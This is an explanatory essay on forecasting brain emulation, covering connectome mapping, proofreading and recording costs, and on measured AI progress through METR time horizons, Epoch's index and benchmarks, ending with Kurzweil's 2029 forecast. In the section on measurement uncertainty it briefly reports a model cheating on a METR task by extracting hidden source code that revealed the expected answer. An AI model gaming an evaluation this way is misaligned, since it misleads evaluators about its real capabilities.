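The tracing software can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge parts of different neurons into one. A single false merge can assign thousands of connections to the wrong cell, so people have to check the results, a step known as proofreading. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches.

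Proofreading has accounted for most of the cost of mapping brains. Balwit reports in *Barcoding Brains* that it made up about 95 percent of the cost of the fruit fly connectome, which came to more than $40 million. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years, while proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. At those prices, halving the cost of imaging would save at most about 2 percent of the total.

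### Four decades of maps

The first complete connectome, of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, took more than ten years. The next complete map of an adult animal's brain came 38 years later.

| Year | Sample | Neurons | Condition of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | Complete |
| 2020 | Fruit fly, about half the brain | 25,000 | Proofread |
| 2024 | Fruit fly, whole brain | 140,000 | Proofread |
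| 2024 | Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 16,000 | 104 neurons fully proofread |
| 2025 | Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 120,000 | Small fraction proofread |

From the worm to the whole fly brain, the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every 4.3 years. At that pace, researchers would finish a mouse brain around 2062 and a human brain around 2106. If progress were linear between the same two maps, researchers would add about 3,700 neurons a year and take 19,000 years to map a mouse brain. Kurzweil is right that a linear forecast makes no sense here, but two complete maps are too few to establish an exponential trend.

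The Human Genome Project doubled its finished sequence every 1.1 to 1.6 years. If the mapped share of a human brain doubled every year from 2024, it would reach the whole brain after about 20 doublings, in the mid-2040s. Even at the genome project's pace, then, brain mapping would miss Kurzweil's date by about fifteen years, and since 1986 it has progressed about four times more slowly than that.

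Current projects aim for smaller steps. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and prepare the facilities for a full map by 2033. Several groups have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons. One group first recorded 70,000 neurons in a fish while the fish performed tasks, and expected to complete the same animal's connectome in 2026.

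### The falling cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm, adjusted for inflation, and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. That 165-fold fall over 39 years means the cost halved every 5.3 years. The cost of sequencing a genome halved every 1.2 years between 2001 and 2022.

At the pace since 1986, the cost would reach $1 per neuron around 2060. A short summary of the same research, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects about $1 by 2030, which would require the cost to halve every nine months. The next table shows the effect of this difference, starting from $100 per neuron in 2025.

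| Project and budget | Cost per neuron needed | Halving every 5.3 years | Halving every nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, $1 billion | $14 | 2040 | 2027 |
| Human, $100 billion | $1.16 | 2059 | 2030 |
| Human, $10 billion | $0.12 | 2077 | 2032 |
| Human, $1 billion | $0.012 | 2094 | 2035 |

The cost of brain mapping could halve every nine months for a few years, since DNA sequencing costs fell even faster after 2007. But that would probably require a change of method like the one in sequencing, and nobody can predict such a change from the past cost of brain maps.

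Cost per neuron is also a poor unit for comparing species. The website *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists the volumes and neuron counts needed to calculate how much tissue a laboratory has to image per neuron.

| Brain | Neurons | Volume | Tissue per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | 290 µm³ |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420 to 460 mm³ | About 6,300 µm³ |
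| Human | 86 billion | 1 to 1.5 million mm³ | 12,000 to 17,000 µm³ |

At $100 per neuron, mapping a fly brain costs about $350 million per cubic millimetre. Mapping a mouse brain for $1 billion would cost $2.3 million per cubic millimetre, so the cost must fall only sevenfold per neuron but about 150-fold per unit of tissue. Fly neurons are finer and need sharper images, which offsets part of the difference. DNA sequencing avoids this discrepancy because reading a base takes much the same work for any animal.

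Even estimates for a single species differ. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for a mouse, while the Wellcome Trust's figures imply $100 to $300 per neuron. The fly connectome cost $40 million, or about $290 per neuron rather than $100, perhaps because that total included developing the methods. Starting the mouse forecast from $1,000 per neuron instead of $100 moves the slow date in the table from 2040 to about 2057.

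### Faster ways to trace neurons

The argument that costs will fall much faster depends on reducing human proofreading. In May 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, which uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, the network estimates whether the result has the shape of a real neuron. Schons says this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That reduction would lower the Wellcome Trust's estimate of the proofreading cost for a mouse brain to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

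Other researchers want to replace the electron microscope with light microscopes, but these normally cannot separate objects closer together than about 200 nanometres, which is too coarse for tracing the thinnest parts of neurons. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The gel attaches to the proteins and swells in water, pulling them apart evenly. If the tissue grows to twenty times its original width, a light microscope can separate details that were originally about 10 nanometres apart.

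Light microscopes also show colour, so researchers can learn which chemicals a neuron uses to signal by attaching fluorescent dyes to chosen proteins. Researchers need this information to model how neurons affect each other, but electron microscopes produce grey images that contain little of it.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, uses colour to make neurons easier to trace. Its researchers use harmless viruses to carry the genes for a set of small marker proteins into the brain. Each neuron makes a random selection of these proteins, which serves as a barcode. The researchers stain the tissue for one group of markers after another and combine the images. Software can then recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same neuron because they carry the same markers.

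If a neuron can have or lack each of n markers, there are 2^n possible barcodes, so 17 markers give about 131,000. According to Balwit, E11 Bio can produce more than 100,000 combinations. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so many of them would share a barcode, but this causes confusion only where two neurons with the same barcode run close together.

E11 Bio hopes to map a whole mouse brain in five years for $100 million. Balwit cautions that nobody yet knows how much labour the company's barcodes will save. Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars if software takes over nearly all the proofreading, and multiplies that by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but at least 2,000 times the volume, so $100 billion may be too low even if the mouse estimate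 is right.

### Recording living brains

Laboratories can image preserved tissue for years with as many microscopes as they can afford. To record a living brain, they have to capture the activity of all its neurons at once, and their ability to do this has improved more slowly than DNA sequencing did.

Electrodes can detect a neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it uses to signal, with millisecond precision. They typically record from a few hundred to a few thousand neurons, and inserting more electrodes damages more tissue. For optical recording, researchers genetically alter neurons so that they glow when active. A microscope can record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex this way, but the glow changes too slowly to show every spike, and the microscope cannot image neurons deep in the brain.

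In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years. Optical methods have since raised the pace. Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons recorded by the number of samples per second, and find that this product has grown roughly 100-fold since 2008, doubling every 2.6 years. The short summary of their research gives a slower long-run rate of fivefold per decade since the 1980s, or a doubling every 4.3 years.

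By Schons's figures, recording a million neurons 20 times a second produces 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. If capacity doubled every 2.6 years from the first rate, researchers would reach the mouse in about 24 years and the human in about 50. If it doubled every 4.3 years, they would need about 41 and 85 years. Both forecasts may be too optimistic, because light scatters in deep tissue and no existing method can cover a whole mammalian brain.

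Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to separate individual neurons and spikes. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, and the worm recordings last only minutes. A crawling worm is difficult to record because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow.

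Zanichelli and colleagues propose inferring much of the activity of a mouse or human brain from preserved tissue, rather than recording the whole brain. They would first learn how a neuron's structure predicts its activity by collecting maps, recordings and molecular data from the same individual flies, fish and worms. If this works, the slow growth of recording will matter much less. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly little explored.

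### Models that run

Critics of brain emulation often point to the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for forty years, and a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, but nobody has fully emulated its 302 neurons. The best models combine the wiring diagram with a simulated body and reproduce some of the worm's movements.

The diagram leaves out much of what a model needs, including the strength of each connection and how the chemicals that spread between neurons change their behaviour. Recordings help, but many different settings of a model can produce the same activity. To choose between them, researchers have to stimulate particular neurons and see how the others respond. Schons adds that the worm is unusually hard to record, so a failure to emulate it does not prove that larger animals cannot be emulated.

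A 2024 model of the fruit fly was more successful. A group in Berkeley connected 140,000 simple model neurons according to the fly's connectome and fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons. The model's activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and it also reproduced part of the grooming circuit. This is good evidence that a map alone can predict some of what a brain does. But most of the neurons stayed silent, and the model could not learn, fly or court a mate.

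Simulating a large number of neurons is much easier than copying a particular brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. They had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan rather than emulating an actual brain, and they gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed.

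Two expensive European projects were held back by the same shortage of data. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 and said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. They had measured only a small fraction of the connections and used statistical rules to fill in the rest. The project ended in 2024 without a model of a whole human brain.

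The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram also helped found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and the project shifted from simulating the brain towards building shared tools. It produced detailed brain atlases, a computing platform for neuroscientists, brain-inspired computers and models that help surgeons plan epilepsy operations. Markram had expected supercomputers to make a human brain model possible, but supercomputers improved much faster than the data needed to build one.

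### The slowest component sets the date

Because an emulation needs every component, the last one to arrive determines the date. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, writes this as

date of emulation = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

Here neuroscience means the knowledge needed to turn a scan into a working model. Suppose each of the three components has an independent 50 percent chance of being ready by 2045. The chance that all three are ready is then 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. For an even chance of emulation by 2045, each would need a probability of about 79 percent. The combined chance is higher if progress in one area helps another, as better scans would help neuroscience.

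Sandberg ran 100,000 simulations of brain emulation, each with random values for the required level of detail, the budget, the growth of computing power and the length of the research. In half of the cases where emulation succeeded, it arrived before 2064, and in only 2.4 percent before 2040. Hardware was the last component to be ready in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. When Sandberg used Nordhaus's data on computing power instead, the median moved to 2059 and neuroscience became the most common bottleneck.

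The model assumes that serious work on scanning starts within thirty years and then takes about a decade, by analogy with the Human Genome Project. Sandberg therefore assumed much of what Kurzweil claims about scanning, but his median date was still more than thirty years later than Kurzweil's. He warns that the results mostly reflect his own guesses, especially about neuroscience, where nobody can say which past projects are comparable.

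More recent assessments no longer treat hardware as the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain with simple neuron models would take about 10^19 operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. Moving the data between chips would be harder than doing the calculations, but they consider the lack of biological data a more fundamental limit. Their conclusion could change if an accurate model needed molecular detail, which would raise the computing requirement by a factor of a million or more.

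Schons gives dates and budgets, each depending on success at the stage before.

| Emulation | Date | Cost | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Three to eight years from 2026 | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years |

The costs for mice and humans could also be ten times higher. With the longest delay, the first human emulation would arrive close to 2100. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave the same estimate of three to eight years for the small animals and "a few decades" for humans. This agreement is weak confirmation, since one of the institute's researchers helped write the 2025 report. The institute's late co-founder, Paul Allen, was more sceptical of Kurzweil's timetable and argued that the brain becomes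 harder to understand as researchers learn more about it.

More funding could bring these dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and no government has promised it a budget like the one the Human Genome Project had from the start. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps, such as proofreading, but doubts that it will shorten the whole process as much. Laboratories still have to prepare, cut and stain tissue, and the chemistry limits how fast they can do this.

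Schons's forecast for humans also describes a generic brain, assembled from the data of many people. Kurzweil's most ambitious forecast was that a computer would one day run a copy of a particular person, with their memories and personality. That would require a complete scan of one brain and a reliable way to recover what its synapses had stored. Schons does not give a date for when such a copy might be possible.

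## Measured progress in AI, 2023 to 2026

Engineers built today's leading AI systems without a map of the brain. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series learn from huge amounts of text, and their makers then train them further on tasks such as programming. We need a unit of capability comparable to dollars per watt to tell whether their abilities grow exponentially, and no obvious one exists.

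Most AI tests report the percentage of questions a model gets right. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon reach the top of each test, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores mean something different. Forecasters therefore have no long series of scores to extrapolate.

### Measuring ability in human hours

In 2025, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

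METR first pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

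A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
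|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
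| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from the table METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the values for recent models. The correction lowered some of them by 20 percent. The last two rows use the corrected scale, and their ranges come from Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

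From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Kurzweil's double exponential requires a shrinking doubling time, but these estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. With its older set of tasks, the estimates were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

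The measurements are least reliable for the best models. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. It warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Timothy Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy".

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested the same way, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts.

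*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main results from The Information. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete has been doubling roughly every 110 days. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the results support continued exponential growth but cannot show whether the growth is still speeding up.

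### A forecast from late 2025

A forecaster could try to predict the horizon of the best model in February 2026 from those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released 109 days apart. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 73 days after Opus 4.5.

| Method | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line through the two models | 6.5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.9 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 7.8 hours |
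| Doubling every 89 days | 9.4 hours |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

The fastest exponential came closest, but every forecast lies within METR's range of 5 to 66 hours. Correcting the starting values would lower all the forecasts by up to a fifth. A forecaster in December could not have used the 89-day figure, which METR published at the end of January. With the older figures available in December, a straight line still gives 6.5 hours, and doubling every 109 days gives 7.7.

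Over ten weeks, a straight line and an exponential are too close to tell apart with such noisy data. A forecast starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thirteen months before METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, is a much better test. A straight line from GPT-4 through Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicts a horizon of 1.5 hours for March 2026. METR's early 2025 doubling time of seven months gives 3.6 hours, and an exponential through the same two models gives 4.9 hours.

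The result was at least 16 hours, and even the bottom of its range was 8.5 hours. That was more than ten times the linear forecast and three to four times the exponential ones. Exponential forecasts would also have underestimated progress in DNA sequencing after 2007.

### How far to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks of that length takes seven doublings, and from the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra it takes between five and six.

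| Doubling time | From 16 hours in March 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years (late 2027) | 1.4 years (early 2028) |
| 3.6 months | 2.1 years (spring 2028) | 1.7 years (spring 2028) |
| Four months | 2.3 years (mid-2028) | 1.9 years (mid-2028) |
| 196 days | 3.7 years (late 2029) | 3.0 years (late 2029) |

A straight line through 16 and 40 hours would take about 41 years. Choosing between linear and exponential growth matters far more here than choosing a doubling time, though two years is still a large difference to anyone making plans.

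Forecasters have disagreed about the doubling time even when using the same record. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for that year and 185 for 2024. Five months later, METR's new tasks implied faster growth, partly because they raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 percent. METR will also find these forecasts increasingly hard to check, because timing people on a 2,000-hour task would mean paying each of them for a year.

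### The same progress on a straight line

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model estimates each AI model's capability and each test's difficulty together, so the index can compare AI models that took different tests. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Thirteen months earlier, GPT-5 scored 150.

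According to Epoch AI, the best score rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but has since risen by a roughly constant 14 to 16 points a year. That growth looks linear, although METR's time horizon grew exponentially over the same period.

The two measures agree once we convert between them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent success:

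horizon = constant × 2^(index / 5)

At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. At 16 points, it doubles every 3.8 months. A steady rise in the index is therefore equivalent to a steady doubling of the horizon, and neither scale is the natural one. If the value of an AI model depends on the length of task it can take over, the horizon's exponential growth matters more than the index's linear rise. The index has no unit of its own, so a five-point rise means little until we connect it to something people care about.

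The index can be used to test for acceleration, because its line would bend upwards if the doubling time shrank. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so any bend is slight.

Anthropic's data show a stronger acceleration. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Unreleased models account for part of the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview.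 Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would speed up its own progress without advancing the frontier. Outsiders cannot easily resolve this, because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### From near zero to solved

Progress looks much more dramatic on individual tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments where a player must work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored 0.5 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

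If we treat each score as a chance of success, the odds (success divided by failure) doubled about every 19 days from March to July and every 21 days from July to September. The growth was close to exponential throughout, but this is hard to see in percentage scores, which stay near zero and then rise sharply. Someone who saw 0.5 percent in March could easily have concluded that models were nowhere near solving the test. Percentage scores must also flatten near 100, so they follow an S-curve regardless of how the underlying ability changes.

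The final score also depended on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a system OpenAI designed to help the model manage information. The ARC Prize Foundation cautions that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are more closed and predictable than the real world.

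The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, although Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between.

Test designers then build a harder test. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of long professional tasks on which the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 percent. Every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Low scores on a new test are weak evidence of slow progress, since designers choose tasks that current models fail. Fast gains afterwards are equally weak evidence of general ability, because each test covers a small part of what people do.

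### Which inputs can keep growing

AI companies have improved their models by using more computing power and better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently grown by only 30 to 49 percent a year, so most of the increase came from larger budgets. If budgets stopped growing, the next tenfold increase in computing power for training would take six to nine years instead of about a year and a half.

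The largest technology companies cannot keep increasing their investment at the present rate for long. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of this is for AI. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring the yearly total to about $7 trillion, more than a fifth of current US GDP.

Spending on AI use is growing even faster in some places. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. At that pace, spending would increase about 300-fold in a year, so growth has to slow soon.

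Better algorithms let companies get the same performance from less computing power. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. Budgets limit this progress only indirectly, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Some new algorithms may also show their advantage only in larger training runs, and would be hard to discover if those runs stopped growing.

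Part of the recent acceleration may come from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Reinforcement learning once used a small share of training compute, so companies could expand it much faster than their total budgets. A company that raises that share from 1 to 50 percent gets a 50-fold increase without buying more chips. Because companies cannot repeat this increase, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in the horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year towards the earlier threefold. The 3.6-month doubling in METR's November update is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

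Researchers also disagree about what caused the acceleration at Anthropic. METR attributes most of it to the use of AI in research and rules out faster growth in computing power. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

### Fifty percent is a low bar

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a measure based on 50 percent success does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of current AI.

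On METR's curve, requiring a higher success rate shortens a model's time horizon. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50 percent success and, according to Naam, about four hours at 80 percent. A curve with β equal to 1 passes through both points, and extending it gives the other values in this table.

| Success rate | Horizon for Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
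| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours |
| 95% | 50 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The last three values are rough. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

METR replies that the horizons at 50 and 80 percent success rates have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, Marcus's objection moves the forecast date back without changing the growth rate. A 10-minute horizon is between six and seven doublings short of 16 hours. At four months per doubling, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 99 percent would arrive a little over two years after Claude Mythos Preview. This reply fails if horizons at high success rates grow more slowly than the 50 percent horizon.

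### Benchmark tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI can replace human workers. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, involve no other people, rarely require careful use of limited resources and seldom penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times came from a small, unrepresentative group.

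METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential trends in other fields similar to those in software, but very different time horizons. METR has also found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer checks it.

The November update included tasks that require more judgement. In one, models had to design tests that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is progress, but METR has too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time.

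OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives better evidence about real work. It estimates how often AI agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without help. The rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. The next table gives the overall rates and the time horizons implied by fitting METR's curve to them, using typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

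| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% values are uncertain because they lie well outside the measured range and come from a curve based on only two success rates. But Naam, who used more detailed data and adjusted for unclear tasks and faulty tools, also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes and Google's at about nine. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, and he finds that the gap is growing.

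Much of the gap may come from how people estimate task length. METR's times are for skilled people new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster. A constant factor of ten would explain most of a 33-fold gap but not its growth. The gap may have grown partly because OpenAI's researchers gave agents harder tasks as the models improved. If they did, the company's figures understate progress.

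Comparing costs avoids some of these problems. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each 1 percent gain in speed had taken about $2,500 worth of human labour, and gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. AI was better value than human researchers only on budgets below a limit that ranged from zero to $3,300, depending on the model.

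## Forecasts of when human-level AI arrives

Kurzweil has forecast since 1999 that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he kept that date in his 2024 book. His standard is a demanding form of the Turing test, in which judges question a computer and several people by text and try to tell which is the computer. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on the forecast. Three judges each spend two hours with every contestant. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of them that it is human and must also rank well when they order the contestants by how human they seem.

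Shorter tests are much easier to pass. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a particular character. The judges took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet that a machine will pass the longer test runs until the end of 2029.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029

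Kurzweil's date came from a chain of forecasts about hardware, brain scans and software.

| Step | Kurzweil's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain | 2010 | 2013, by his estimate of the brain |
| $1,000 of hardware matches the brain | 2023 | Only by the lower estimate in his 2024 book |
| Scans reveal how the brain's regions work | 2020s | Researchers have mapped about 1 mm³ of human brain in detail |
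| Engineers copy the brain's methods | By 2029 | They built today's AI without doing so |
| A computer passes the long Turing test | 2029 | Still open |

Neural networks are partly inspired by neuroscience. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logical switches in 1943, and experiments on the visual system of cats later influenced networks that recognise images. But Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017 to improve machine translation, and they did so without relying on brain scans.

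Kurzweil also expected computers to learn by reading the world's literature, but only after they could understand language. Instead, developers trained networks to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and the networks learned to handle language from that training.

Hardware progress was still essential. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which $1 billion of hardware in 2000 would have needed more than 250 years to perform by Kurzweil's formula. He correctly predicted that cheap computing would make human-like abilities possible, but he was wrong about where the software would come from. If a computer passes his test in 2029, his date will have been correct even though his reasoning was partly mistaken.

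### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's forecasts in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They mainly disputed his claim that a "singularity", with machines far more intelligent than people, would occur by 2045. They also doubted that human-level AI would exist by then.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Developers could get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered all three unlikely by 2045.

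Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a complicated natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories to make further progress. Their example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was the brain. They said that understanding its neural structure was "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study kept revealing more variation. They added that software had improved far more slowly than hardware, and that the AI programs of the time failed outside narrow tasks such as chess.

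Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen appeared not to have read the book he was criticising. He argued that software was improving, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000 to the speedup, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

Kurzweil answered the complexity brake by arguing that the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring in detail. Human DNA takes about 800 million bytes to store. In a passage quoted in Science 2.0's *After Singularity Music Quality Will Be Even Crappier*, he estimated that removing the repetition leaves about 50 million bytes, roughly half of them for the brain. The brain has at least 100 trillion connections, and storing even one byte for each would take 125,000 times as much space as the uncompressed genome. Kurzweil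 argued that engineers could therefore model the brain at the level of its repeated patterns, just as someone can model a pancreas without simulating every part of every cell.

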